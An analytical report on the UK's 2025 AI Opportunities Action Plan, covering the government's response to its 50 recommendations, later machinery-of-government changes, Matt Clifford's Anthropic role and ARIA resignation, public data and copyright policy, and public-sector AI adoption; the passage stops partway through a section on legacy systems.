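# Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan: data, public-sector adoption, talent, copyright and sovereign AI

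## Who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and how much of it did the government accept?

The technology investor Matt Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a report of 50 recommendations on artificial intelligence, for the British government. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it on 13 January 2025, with a second paper in which the government answered each recommendation. The recommendations cover data centres, public data, copyright, skills, visas and the use of AI in public services. The last is for a new state unit to work with companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general systems of the day.

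Clifford became the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science, in 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). He also advised the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak. After Labour won the general election of July 2024, the new Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, commissioned the plan as one of his first acts in the post, according to his foreword to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). In 2025 the Labour prime minister, Keir Starmer, made Clifford his adviser on AI opportunities. The post was unpaid, and Clifford left it after six months for personal reasons, according to the Guardian report excerpted in AInauten's *Architect of British government's AI strategy joins Anthropic*.

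### Goals, principles and the "asymmetric bet"

Clifford set the government three goals and gave each a section of the plan. The first was to invest in the foundations of AI, meaning computing power, data, skilled people and regulation. The second was to push adoption hard across the economy, with the public sector piloting and scaling AI quickly. The third was for Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", by becoming the best state partner for the companies that build frontier AI and by having national champions, firms that a state supports because it wants a leading company of its own in a strategic industry. Clifford wanted Britain to have some say over the "values, safety and governance" of future AI as well as a share of the money.

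He also named four principles. "Be on the side of innovators" means officials should ask whether each measure helps people trying to do new and ambitious things in the UK. "Invest in becoming a great customer" means using the government's large procurement budget to improve services and build up British suppliers, though Clifford warned that doing this well would take "radical change". "Crowd in capital and talent" is a principle because Britain is a medium-sized country with little public money to spare, so private investors and people from abroad have to supply much of what the plan needs. The last principle is to build on existing strengths, such as companies that apply AI to particular uses, and on newer ones, such as robotics and AI for science.

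Taken literally, the innovators' test is one-sided because it doesn't account for people harmed by someone else's innovation. Those people turned out to matter a good deal over copyright.

The plan rests on an argument about risk. Clifford judged that experts, on balance, expected rapid progress in AI to continue, though he did not claim to know what AI would look like in ten years. If progress slowed, Britain would still gain from using existing systems and from better infrastructure and skills. If it continued, a country with a stake in advanced AI could help to shape science, technology and work instead of leaving those decisions to others. He therefore thought underinvesting was much riskier than overinvesting, and in the text DSIT published he calls this "a crucial asymmetric bet".

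The forecast has held up, since AI systems kept improving quickly through 2025 and 2026. But the argument holds only if British spending buys a stake, which is far from obvious for a country with a tight budget when most of the companies at the frontier are American. If the sum is too small to buy any influence, Britain loses the money even if AI keeps improving quickly, which was the reason for spending it. The argument also depends on the spending keeping most of its value if progress slows. Skilled people and well-kept data probably do, but AI chips age fast. Clifford assumes in a footnote that by 2030 a pound will buy eight times as much computing power, which is a reason to wait as well as to buy. The argument also leaves out what else the government could do with the money. And it lumps 50 measures together, although some, such as a change to a visa list, cost very little and would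 be worth making on much weaker grounds.

Even granting all of that, the asymmetry is a decent reason to prepare but gives almost no support for any particular budget. Whether to spend £500 million or £50 billion depends on how much each further pound adds to the stake, and Clifford's argument would be the same at either figure. It also doesn't lead to his main target for public computing, a twentyfold expansion by 2030 of the AI Research Resource, the state-funded computers that researchers can use. His footnote to that target assumes that computing requirements will grow fourfold every year. At that rate, a twentyfold expansion covers a little over two years of growth, and five years would need about a thousandfold. A twentyfold expansion may still be sensible, but it needs a different justification.

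### What "accepted" meant

In his foreword to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), Starmer wrote that he was "happy to endorse it and take the recommendations forward". The paper's table, which lists a response and a date for every recommendation, is less clear-cut than the common claim that the government accepted all 50.

| Government's answer | Number | Recommendations |
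|---|---|---|
| "Agree", with an undertaking to do something | 34 | All those not listed below |
| "Agree", with a promise to explore, scope or consider | 13 | 7 to 12, 20, 33, 38 to 41, 44 |
| "Partially agree" | 2 | 13, 21 |
| No verdict, only a consultation | 1 | 24 |

The partial agreements commit the government to little. On recommendation 13, which proposed a licensed collection of British media for training AI, ministers said they would talk to the bodies concerned and "consider the potential role of government". On recommendation 21, which proposed visas for graduates of the foreign universities that produce the best AI talent, they pointed mostly to routes that already existed. Their one-sentence response to recommendation 24, on copyright, was that the government had launched a consultation. The delivery date for that recommendation, the end of 2024, had passed before the paper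 came out.

Some of the plain agreements are also narrower than what Clifford asked for. Recommendation 1 asked for a long-term infrastructure plan "backed by a 10-year investment commitment". DSIT agreed, but committed itself only to a ten-year "roadmap", not to the investment. Its response to recommendation 43, which was to procure smartly from AI companies, only restates the recommendation. Other agreements are firm. The government said it would create the unit in recommendation 50 and listed what the unit would do.

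The government may have qualified its answers in good faith. It was responding before its 2025 Spending Review, when departments could hardly promise money they did not yet have, and the paper presents the answers as a policy still in development. But "accepted all 50" describes Starmer's endorsement better than it describes the table, where 16 of the 50 answers do not clearly commit the government to doing what Clifford recommended. That count excludes answers that agreed to a recommendation but reduced its scope.

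### The count of 38 out of 50

The wording of those answers affects how to read the government's measure of progress. A year later, Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, wrote in DSIT's progress update, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), that the government had "met 38 of the 50 actions". The update's introduction is worded more carefully, stating that the government had "met our commitments against" 38 of the 50. If those are the commitments in the response table, as seems natural, DSIT could meet a commitment to scope a service by scoping it, whether or not anyone ever used the service.

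DSIT's update lists some projects both as achievements and as work still to do. It counts five AI Growth Zones, areas where data centres get help with planning and power, as an achievement, but says the government still has to bring them "from designation to delivery". It also counts the Sovereign AI Unit, backed by up to £500 million, as an achievement, but says the government has yet to make it fully operational.

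So the count of 38 measures whether officials did what they had said they would do. That is worth knowing, and many government plans never get a public count, but it doesn't measure whether services improved or British AI companies grew. MPs made a similar complaint about a related programme, the government's roadmap for digital government. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) concluded that "overarching metrics to assess delivery" would have made the roadmap significantly better.

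### A new government and no DSIT

Six months after the update, both ministers who had signed it were out of office. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, and Young (2026) reported in *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe* that Kendall left the government in his first reshuffle. Burnham then abolished DSIT. The official reason, given in the UK government's 22 July fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, is that technology underlies all industry and public services and is not a separate sector, so DSIT's functions belong in the departments where they can have most effect.

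The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and the AI Security Institute, the state body that studies the risks of advanced AI. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is to drive the overall strategy. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reports how the other responsibilities were divided as of September. The business department, renamed the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), is responsible for AI growth, investment and infrastructure. The culture department is responsible for digital government and digital skills. Lord Vallance chairs the Taskforce, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works for both the prime minister's office and BIST. As a result, at least two departments now share the work that the 2025 response gave to a single "Digital Centre of Government" inside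 DSIT.

The handover was slow. Within days, peers put an urgent question on AI funding and strategy (Saran, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, 2026). In early August Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, complained that the distribution of DSIT's teams "remains unconfirmed" (Civil Service World, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, 2026). In September three ministers admitted in a letter, which Koopman reported, that a "small number of policy areas" had still not been assigned to a department and that some staff did not know where they would work. In a letter of 13 October, Dame Caroline Dinenage, chair of the culture committee, still had to ask which minister and department were responsible for copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

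The fact sheet does not mention the Action Plan. In 2025 DSIT had an AI Opportunities Unit to track the plan's delivery and report to the Technology Secretary, but that post no longer exists. The prime minister's priorities have also changed. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, contrasts Starmer's focus on growth, which Starmer expected to come partly from AI, with Burnham's stated priorities of living costs, regional devolution and social care. But AI strategy is now handled close to the prime minister and the AI minister attends Cabinet, which may give the subject more weight than DSIT could. It is too early to know which of these changes will matter more.

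### Clifford, Anthropic and ARIA

On 2 September 2026, Clifford announced that he was joining Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, as managing director for international affairs. He would lead its work with governments outside North America, as part of a policy and global affairs team of 70, according to the technology news site The Stack. He said he was joining because decisions about AI's impact "shouldn't be made by any one actor", people everywhere want agency over the technology, and Anthropic takes this seriously. He planned to remain chair of ARIA.

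The government had known about the job for a month. In a later letter to Onwurah, Chris McDonald, the science minister, wrote that officials learned of it on 31 July, assessed the conflict of interest under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, and agreed safeguards in August (McDonald, 2026). Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and nothing he learned at ARIA was to be used to the company's advantage. Anthropic defended the arrangement on the day of the announcement. *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the company also said ARIA's executives, not its chair, make procurement decisions and decide programme-level spending.

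Onwurah was not persuaded, and in a letter of 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) she called the double role "a clear conflict of interest", since much of the research that ARIA funds involves AI. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) cites both the Guardian's report that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out and Clifford's own statement that he did not want the new job to "become a distraction" from ARIA's work. Clifford also said that nobody had asked him to resign. Both accounts could be true, because public criticism from a committee chair is pressure even if nobody asks for a resignation.

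Darling (2026) makes the fullest case against Clifford in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*. Darling argues that British startups will now compete for government contracts with a lobbyist who knows every politician and official who matters, and who got that access because he was supposed to champion those startups. He also objects that ARIA's chair can see confidential details of British companies that Anthropic, which has been buying startups, might want to acquire. This second objection is stronger, because Anthropic's point about who decides ARIA's spending doesn't answer it. A chair who leaves the room for a vote may still have read the papers. The August safeguards did cover information, but outsiders have little way to check whether such promises are kept.

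Onwurah and Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, questioned the government's judgement. In the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Byrne asked what criteria officials had applied, whether they had considered how the arrangement would look, and whether ministers would publish the assessments. Neither MP alleged that Clifford had misused information or steered money. He had delivered the Action Plan about 20 months before he took the job, so the job is poor evidence about how he wrote it.

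McDonald replied to Onwurah on 18 September that he was confident in the safeguards. He had agreed that Clifford should stay as interim chair until 6 November, on stricter terms. ARIA would make no partnerships with Anthropic during that time and would report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the rules. He also asked officials to look at ways to strengthen how BIST handles conflicts of interest. His letter lists the September terms one by one and summarises the August ones in a sentence. He did not give a general answer to Onwurah's question about when a conflict is too serious for recusal to be enough.

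## What did the plan propose on public data and copyright, and what followed?

Eight of Clifford's recommendations concern the material that developers use to train AI. Numbers 7 to 12 cover data, much of it held by the state, number 13 covers the sale of British cultural archives, and number 24 covers copyright law. Ministers could do much about public data on their own authority, but on copyright they had to deal with authors, musicians and publishers, most of whom did not want the change Clifford proposed.

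### Data that models have not seen

Developers have already copied much of the public web, and another copy of the same text adds little to a model. In the plan, published by DSIT, Clifford therefore put most value on data that is missing from current training sets and "encodes new insights about the world". The state has plenty of data that nobody else can collect, such as hospital scans and benefit records, and Clifford hoped that access to it would also draw researchers and investors to Britain. Some missing data, such as councils' parking records, would improve few models. Clifford partly addressed this by telling the government to work out what its data was worth.

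Recommendation 7, the most concrete, was that the government should quickly identify at least five high-impact public datasets to try to open to AI researchers and innovators, taking account of privacy, national security and public trust as well as economic value. Recommendation 8 was to collect new data as well as release existing data, with open calls for proposals. Clifford's example was UK Biobank, a large health database built for research. Recommendation 11 was to pay for new datasets and the systems that gather them, and to clean up existing datasets with AI tools.

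Recommendation 9 was to publish guidelines on releasing data in a form that AI developers can use. Recommendation 10 was to offer start-ups and researchers who settled in Britain public computing power together with access to proprietary data. Recommendation 12 covered private data. Clifford wanted the Research Excellence Framework, which grades university research, to give academics more credit for building datasets, and the government to encourage a market in curating them. Ministers agreed to all six recommendations, but committed only to exploring, scoping or considering them.

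### Privacy

Much of the most valuable public data is about identifiable people. Clifford suggested using synthetic data, artificial records that a program generates after learning the statistical patterns in real ones. Synthetic hospital records might have the right mix of ages, diagnoses and drugs without including any real patient. But a program that follows the originals closely can reproduce someone with a rare disease almost exactly, and one that follows them loosely loses the rare patterns a medical researcher may be looking for. Synthetic data also contains only what the program learned from the originals. It is better for testing software than for finding new insights, which were the reason Clifford valued public data.

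Secure research environments keep the real records where they are. Approved researchers log in, run their analysis and take away only results that staff have checked. One example is OpenSAFELY, a system for analysing NHS patient records. Speakers cited it as a precedent at the event described in King's College London's *Developing the UK National Data Library for public benefit*.

This works well when the result is a table of averages. A trained AI model is much harder to check because it can memorise parts of its training data. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which discusses this problem for copyright works, says the risk rises when the dataset is small and repetitive. If a company trains a model on patient records and takes the model away, it may also be taking some of the records.

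### What the National Data Library became

Labour had promised a National Data Library (NDL) in its 2024 manifesto, and Clifford saw it as the way to deliver his data proposals. The government took a long time to decide what the library would be. In *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is*, the journalist James O'Malley recalls asking people connected with DSIT for a couple of years without getting a clear answer.

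The programme has over £100 million, according to a January progress update, the UK government's *National Data Library* (2026). The update also announced five test projects, which officials call "kickstarters":

- **Energy bills:** connecting records of earnings, benefits and energy use to find households that need help with their bills.
- **Health and work:** sharing information between services, so that people with long-term conditions repeat themselves less and get the support they are entitled to.
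- **Social care:** gathering scattered data on adult social care, so that councils and providers can see local need.
- **Legal guidance:** preparing the National Archives' legal data for AI systems, so that small firms can get cheap advice.
- **Weather:** combining Met Office data with AI tools and computing power to help businesses and councils plan.

Only the legal and weather projects would clearly give AI developers something to build with. The others mostly help public bodies and care providers use each other's data, which may well do more good but wasn't the purpose of recommendation 7. *Data maturity* (2026), from the Government Digital Service (GDS), reports an early result from related work with the National Archives. Connecting AI systems to data through MCP, a common standard for such links, made a significant difference to the quality of their answers.

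The NDL launched in June 2026 (Wray, *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project*). It is a relaunch of data.gov.uk, the government's catalogue of open datasets, which dates from 2010. Ian Murray, then the digital minister, told O'Malley that it was "essentially the top skin for what we've already got". On the same day, ministers announced a project to connect health, education and childcare data in three local authorities, but O'Malley found that the project had almost nothing to do with the website.

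In *The National Data Library*, Lanman and Panayotova (2026) say their team removed 60,818 broken links from the catalogue and cut the share of links that fail from over 30% to about 7%. They also say that the National Data Library (NDL) links to data and does not hold it. The NDL team's October roadmap (National Data Library, 2026) lists data hosting, data exchange tools and any power to make departments publish as out of scope. It places helping users find data that isn't already open under "Later", a heading for aims rather than commitments.

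In October, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked a question that bears on whether the government has opened five datasets to AI developers. He wanted to know how many datasets were available through the NDL to accredited researchers and to commercial developers, and the median wait for access (Spencer and Peacock, 2026, *Research*). The minister, Stephanie Peacock, gave none of these figures. She replied that the NDL had over 80 new collection pages and listed more than 46,000 other datasets, most of which anyone could download immediately.

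In one sense, developers have thousands of datasets. But the National Data Library team chose the collections from "the UK's most widely used public datasets", which developers are most likely to have already, whereas Clifford wanted to open up data they were unlikely to have. Neither the January update, the roadmap nor Peacock's answer names five datasets newly opened to AI developers, so recommendation 7 looks unfulfilled almost two years on.

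The government has done more on some of the other recommendations. GDS and DSIT published the guidelines, and GDS surveyed businesses and researchers about the data they want, a modest version of the open calls in recommendation 8. On recommendation 10, the government cites Genomics England, whose secure environment holds genetic data alongside the computing power to analyse it. The government also plans to link the Isambard-AI supercomputer to a new data facility.

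The biggest sum is for the Health Data Research Service, which has up to £600 million from the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. It is meant to give researchers secure access to national and regional health datasets through a single point. Officials set deadlines of December 2026 for starting delivery and December 2030 for full operation.

### Quality, power and price

The Open Data Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for better use of data, tested the government's idea by building a prototype, "NDL-Lite", which brought together more than 100,000 public datasets. Horton (2026), in *UK public data ‘not yet usable’ for AI*, reports that the exercise exposed gaps in quality and accessibility and raised serious doubts about whether the data was ready. The government has guidelines and has since repaired links. The repairs help people find files, but they don't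 fix files that machines can't read properly.

O'Malley thinks the biggest missed opportunity was not giving the NDL team power over other departments. GDS transformed government websites in the early 2010s because it could block other departments' digital spending, and the NDL team has no such power. Murray replied that the approach is "more carrot than stick", since departments that share data get more efficient services. That is a fair answer where the department itself benefits, but a poor one for recommendation 7, where the department would pay to clean the data and a start-up would get most of the benefit.

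There is also no rule for what the public should charge for its data. Murray told O'Malley that he wanted as much open data as possible, but he also spoke of "monetisation", and when O'Malley asked how the government would decide between the two, he said "No, not yet". The case for charging is that taxpayers paid for the data and large foreign companies would otherwise get it free. But a price would deter start-ups and academics, the people Clifford most wanted to help, long before it deterred Google. Charging different users different prices might solve this, but it would require some policing.

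Public trust is harder to fix with a pricing rule or a better computer system. A patient who describes symptoms to a doctor has not agreed to help train a company's product, even if nobody could identify her from the data. The UK government replies that it has researched public attitudes and that the health service will have rigorous privacy and ethics safeguards. For now, the NDL mostly avoids the problem by listing data that is already public. The independent group that was supposed to challenge the NDL's design ended in September 2026, a year after it began, according to the UK government's *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026).

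### Recommendation 24 and the start-up with a newspaper archive

Clifford asked the government to reform the copyright rules on text and data mining (TDM), the automated copying and analysis of large bodies of material, so that they were "at least as competitive as the EU". He thought uncertainty about the law was holding back innovation.

If a British start-up subscribes to a newspaper's online archive and downloads articles to train a commercial model, it is copying them and needs the newspaper's permission unless an exception applies. Britain has had an exception for text and data mining (TDM) since 2014, in section 29A of its copyright act. The EU has two, in Articles 3 and 4 of its 2019 copyright directive. All three require lawful access, which the subscription gives.

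| Rule | What it covers | Can the newspaper opt out? | Does it help the start-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 29A | Non-commercial research | No | No, its purpose is commercial |
| EU, Article 3 | Scientific research by research organisations and cultural institutions | No | No, it is neither |
| EU, Article 4 | Mining for any purpose | Yes, in machine-readable form for online works | Yes, unless the newspaper has opted out |

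So the start-up needs a licence in Leeds but might not need one in Paris. Many news sites already use robots.txt, a file that asks automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. If that counts as a valid opt-out, the start-up needs a licence in Paris too. European courts have yet to settle many such details. Article 4 changes fairly little for a publisher with a competent web team, but it matters much more to a freelance photographer whose pictures sit on other people's websites.

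Large companies can avoid British copyright restrictions by training their models abroad, usually in the United States, where they rely on the contested doctrine of "fair use". In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court held that a model trained abroad could in principle be an infringing copy in Britain, but only if it contained copies of the works. The court found that Stability's image model did not. Getty appealed to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. As the law stands, British restrictions most affect firms too small to train abroad.

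### The consultation and the retreat

The government had opened a consultation on 17 December 2024, four weeks before Clifford's plan came out. It preferred an exception much like Article 4, with an opt-out for rights holders and new transparency measures. The government counted 11,520 responses. 81% of respondents wanted a licence to be compulsory in every case, 10% wanted to leave the law alone, and 3% supported the government's preferred option. Even fewer supported a broad exception with no opt-out. DSIT's December 2025 progress statement, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, gave somewhat different percentages because officials had left out the emailed responses.

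These figures don't measure public opinion as a poll would, because most responses came from rights holders and many repeated or adapted template letters. Ministers should have worried more that several of the companies they were trying to attract also disliked the proposal. Some developers of the largest models argued that if opting out were easy, so many people would do it that the exception would hardly matter. Creators argued that opting out would be so hard that companies could in practice take almost anything. The Creators' Rights Alliance called it "significantly burdensome" for individuals and impossible for large volumes of work.

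Any version of the opt-out faces one of these objections, but not both. Developers gain little if opting out is easy, and creators lose a lot if it is hard. A compromise might work, in which owners who care opt out and developers use the remaining works. The UK government admitted that it could not forecast how many works would remain available, so nobody can say whether such a compromise is possible.

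Some creators also objected on principle. UK Music, which represents the music industry, wrote that "consent must be obtained, never assumed", an objection that no technical standard can resolve.

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), which Meta funded, argues for the EU model. Biga concedes that an opt-out gives up some of the growth that unrestricted mining could bring, but he values the control it leaves to creators, provided that they have standard, machine-readable ways to opt out. He adds that copyright still applies to what a trained model produces. That protects a novelist whose sentences a model reproduces word for word, but not an illustrator who loses work to a model that has learned to make similar pictures without copying any particular one.

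Meanwhile the dispute had spread to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Peers led by Baroness Kidron, a film director, repeatedly amended it to make AI companies disclose the copyright works they had used, and the Commons repeatedly removed the amendments. The bill became law in June 2025 without that duty. The Act instead gave the government nine months to publish a report on the subject, a compromise that Fairhurst (2026) explains in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*.

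Ministers were already backing away from the opt-out. In May 2025 sources close to Peter Kyle had indicated that it was only one of several possibilities, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). Twelve days before the deadline, a Lords committee urged the government to rule out any new exception for AI training and to strengthen licensing, transparency and enforcement, according to Pinsent Masons' *Drop plans for AI-related copyright exception, UK ministers urged* (2026).

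In its report of 18 March 2026, the UK government wrote that the opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". It also declined to pursue a broad exception, apply British copyright law to models trained abroad, or intervene in the licensing market. Liz Kendall said the government no longer had a preferred option. The government cited a lack of evidence, and its accompanying impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), offers only "an illustration" of likely costs and benefits.

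One idea survived, a narrower exception for science and research. It might let a company train a model on chemistry papers to look for new drugs, but not train one on songs to write competing songs. This seems a better fit for Britain than the original proposal. The UK government notes that British developers often adapt foreign models to particular tasks rather than train general ones from scratch, and that an opt-out exception might not have changed where the big companies train their models. The narrower exception would still not help the start-up with the newspaper archive if its model writes news.

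Since March there has been little visible progress. In August the government answered a petition for compulsory disclosure, Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, by repeating its promise to look at best practice on transparency. In her October letter, Dinenage also asked Murray, by then minister for the creative industries, what had happened to a consultation on digital replicas of people's voices and faces that the government had planned for the summer. She asked the same about a promised review of how creators can control their work online. Britain's rules on commercial text and data mining remain tighter than the EU's, so by Clifford's standard the government has not delivered recommendation 24.

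### Selling British archives

Recommendation 13 seems at first to contradict recommendation 24. Clifford wanted bodies such as the BBC, the British Library and the Natural History Museum to assemble a "copyright-cleared" collection of British media and license it to AI developers worldwide. A broad copyright exception would let those developers copy anything they could lawfully access, leaving them little reason to pay for a licence. Rights holders called this "competing with free".

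The conflict is real for material on the open web but much weaker for archive material that hasn't been digitised. A TDM exception doesn't give anyone the right to enter an archive and scan its holdings, and a museum can still charge for good images with accurate descriptions. If the exception came with an opt-out, the museum could also opt out its online collection and sell access to it. Clearing the rights may be the harder problem, because a single song can have separate owners for the words, the tune and the recording, and an institution that holds a tape doesn't necessarily own any of them.

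In June 2025 the government promised its version of the idea, the Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace for digitised cultural material. Pinsent Masons reported that Lisa Nandy, then culture secretary, said public institutions were sitting on a "gold-mine of content and data" but lacked the trust and incentives to share it. SXSW London's *Creative Content Exchange* describes the first stage as "a small, closed pilot" to test the concept. The Natural History Museum hosts the team that runs it.

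The Museums Association's *Museums to take part in AI marketplace pilot* (2026) reported that a working platform with 12 cultural institutions was due in the summer of 2026. In late July, *Creative Content Exchange*, from the research funding body UKRI, still described the technology as under development. The government notice *R&D MAP Creative Content Exchange pilot* also announced grants to help early content providers prepare their material and join the platform by May 2027, 28 months after Clifford's plan.

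## How was government meant to adopt AI, and has it done so?

Recommendations 31 to 46 cover how the government uses and buys AI. Clifford wrote in the plan, which DSIT published, that parts of the public sector already used AI well, but often "at small scale and in silos". One council might build a tool that reads old planning files, for instance, but have no budget to help the hundreds of others that still copy theirs out by hand. He proposed a method he called "Scan, Pilot, Scale", in which officials track what AI can do, test it quickly and then spread what works.

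### How the method works

Scanning means matching AI to problems. Clifford wanted an AI lead for each of the Starmer government's five "missions", its broad policy goals, and a central team to follow the technology and the market. Officials would also meet suppliers' product teams to hear about upcoming products and explain what government needed. These meetings are useful, but suppliers could also use them to influence what officials think they need.

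Officials running pilots would follow a consistent framework for deciding whether to build a tool, buy one or run a competition. A prototyping team would have data, language models and computing power ready to use. To staff this work, Clifford proposed a technical career stream in the senior civil service and pay of at least 75% of the private-sector rate, so a specialist who could earn £120,000 at a company would earn at least £90,000 in government. He also wanted robust evaluation, with published results.

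Under recommendation 38, checks on a purchase would grow with the sum spent. A team could fill in a few forms to get a little money for a trial, then face more scrutiny before each larger contract. Start-ups would be paid for the rounds they got through, since few can afford months of unpaid bidding. But cost is a poor measure of risk. A £20,000 trial that wrongly flags benefit claimants as fraudsters could do more harm than a £2 million system for booking meeting rooms.

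To scale AI, the government would need to fund a few proven pilots centrally and run national tenders for services such as the NHS, where local bodies buy separately. Clifford also wanted shared technology that could handle tens or hundreds of millions of interactions with the public. Systems would have to work together, and teams would reuse code and open it to others where possible.

Recommendations 43 to 46 develop Clifford's idea of government as a "great customer". Contracts would set standards for quality and evaluation, and "contemplation" clauses would require contractors to regularly assess and adopt newer technology. These clauses make sense because AI changes so quickly, although a tool that changes after its evaluation needs to be evaluated again. Clifford also wanted government systems to have APIs, standard connections that let other software use them, so that a company's program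 could submit a planning application directly. An online AI Knowledge Hub would share guidance and results, and officials would find some improvements they could make quickly within three months.

DSIT agreed to all 16 recommendations, but on scaling it mostly promised only to scope or explore options.

### The NHS AI Diagnostic Fund

Clifford's example of a tender that led to wide use was the NHS AI Diagnostic Fund, which pays for AI tools that help clinicians with chest X-rays and CT scans. In his terms, "scanning" would mean noticing that hospitals take huge numbers of chest X-rays and that software might help find lung cancer sooner. A pilot would run the software alongside radiologists in a few hospitals and count missed cancers and false alarms.

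The fund belongs to the scaling stage. It allocated £21 million to 12 imaging networks covering 66 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals. This averaged about £320,000 a trust, and the networks could organise the work instead of each trust doing so separately. By January 2026, according to DSIT, a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans, were AI-assisted.

This is the best example of scaling in the government's record, but the fund already existed when Clifford wrote the plan, so the scaling can't all be credited to the plan. The figure also counts scans, not patients who got treatment sooner. Software that flags a suspicious X-ray within minutes helps little if the patient then waits weeks for a CT scan. A better test would compare trusts with and without the software on time to diagnosis, missed cancers and false alarms. For stroke care, Kendall wrote in her foreword to the January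 update that the NHS was using AI to halve treatment time, but she cited no study.

### Reach and results of the other tools

The government also has better figures on reach than on results for most of its other tools. The table draws on the January update, GDS's *Our roadmap for modern digital government* (2026), GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) and an account of the Scout tool published by NISTA, which oversees large government projects.

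| Tool | Purpose | Reach or status | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute | Summarises council meetings | 1,000 officials in 22 councils | Fewer hours, no figure |
| Extract | Turns planning documents into data | Due in all councils by spring 2026 | Forecast of thousands of hours saved |
| Planning decisions | Speeds up simple applications | Tender in November 2025, national use planned for 2027 | Target of 50% less time |
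| AI tutoring | One-to-one help in years 9 to 11 | Trials, with up to 450,000 poorer pupils as the aim | None yet |
| Probation transcription | Summarises meetings with offenders | Over 1,000 officers, over 150,000 meetings | Less paperwork, no figure |
| Consult | Analyses consultation responses | Still in development in May 2026 | Median review time of 23 seconds |
| Scout | Prepares reviews of big projects | Selected teams | Preparation time halved |

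At Consult's median speed, one official could review the 11,520 responses to the copyright consultation in about two working weeks, though long submissions would take longer. That would be a real saving if reviewers still noticed when the software had misread someone. NISTA also reported that Scout was over 90% accurate at mimicking human judgement about what to investigate, but a project review's value may lie in a question that the software misses.

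The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament, used the probation tool as a case study for other public bodies in *Productivity improvement*, published in October 2026. The NAO's advice covers both achieving benefits and sustaining them after a launch, which a count of meetings can't measure.

Ministers have also changed how officials buy AI. The AI Accelerator Tenders are meant to produce tools at regional scale within six months. The January 2026 AI Commercial Strategy favours buying from the market and "challenge-led" procurement, in which officials describe a problem and companies propose solutions. A press release, *Government to take a ‘test and learn’ approach with spending on AI*, promised small budgets for experiments and more money after proof of success, much as Clifford had recommended. These changes are sensible, but DSIT's update gives more detail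 about the new procedures than about what officials have bought through them.

### Why pilots did not spread

The government ran many of its pilots as the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars. According to GDS's *The Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2025), departments owned some of the projects and had help from central experts. One of these was the education department's store of material for AI teaching tools.

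Ten months later, in June 2026, GDS reported that departments could pilot AI successfully, but that scaling was "slow and resource intensive". It said teams struggled to show value early, get through procurement and prepare their data, and departments kept duplicating one another's work. Clifford had diagnosed similar problems 17 months earlier, and GDS was supposed to fix them.

GDS's remedy is fewer, larger projects, including a national AI tutoring programme. One central team can solve a shared problem once, which is a good argument for this approach, but large government technology projects have a poor record. The NAO's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) found £3 billion in extra costs across five digital programmes, from resetting the programmes and running old systems for longer than planned. Clifford's method was a way to make mistakes before they cost much money.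 A national tutoring programme fits that method only if the school trials first show that pupils learn more.

The government has also closed pilots. In January 2025, DSIT said Caddy, a chatbot for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice, would be among the first pilots it scaled. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reported that DSIT had closed Caddy and three other tools by May 2026. The others were Redbox, which summarised policy papers, Parlex, which searched parliamentary debates, and Medguard, which supported pharmacists. Murray, as digital minister, said widely available products had overtaken several of them.

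This is convincing for Redbox, because any good commercial chatbot can now summarise a policy paper, and stopping a pilot for that reason is not a failure. It is less obvious that a general chatbot can replace a specialised tool such as Caddy. Murray said in the same letter that DSIT had paused its strategy, due in March, on when to build technology and when to buy it. DSIT had originally promised a framework for making that choice about AI by summer 2025.

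### Old systems and too few specialists

Differences in data probably explain much of the gap between the good pilots and the slow scaling. A pilot can succeed with data that someone has cleaned by hand, but a national service has to use live records, which may be spread across several old systems that don't link records for the same person.

The government estimates that 28% of its technology is "legacy", meaning outdated (HTN's *Roadmap for modern digital government sets out key aims* (2026)). In June 2026 the NAO warned that old systems and poor data were also hampering financial management across government (Public Finance's *Legacy systems and data issues undermining financial management* (2026)). The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine value for money, had told departments to explain in their business cases how they would handle problems caused by changing old systems and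 data (PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025)).

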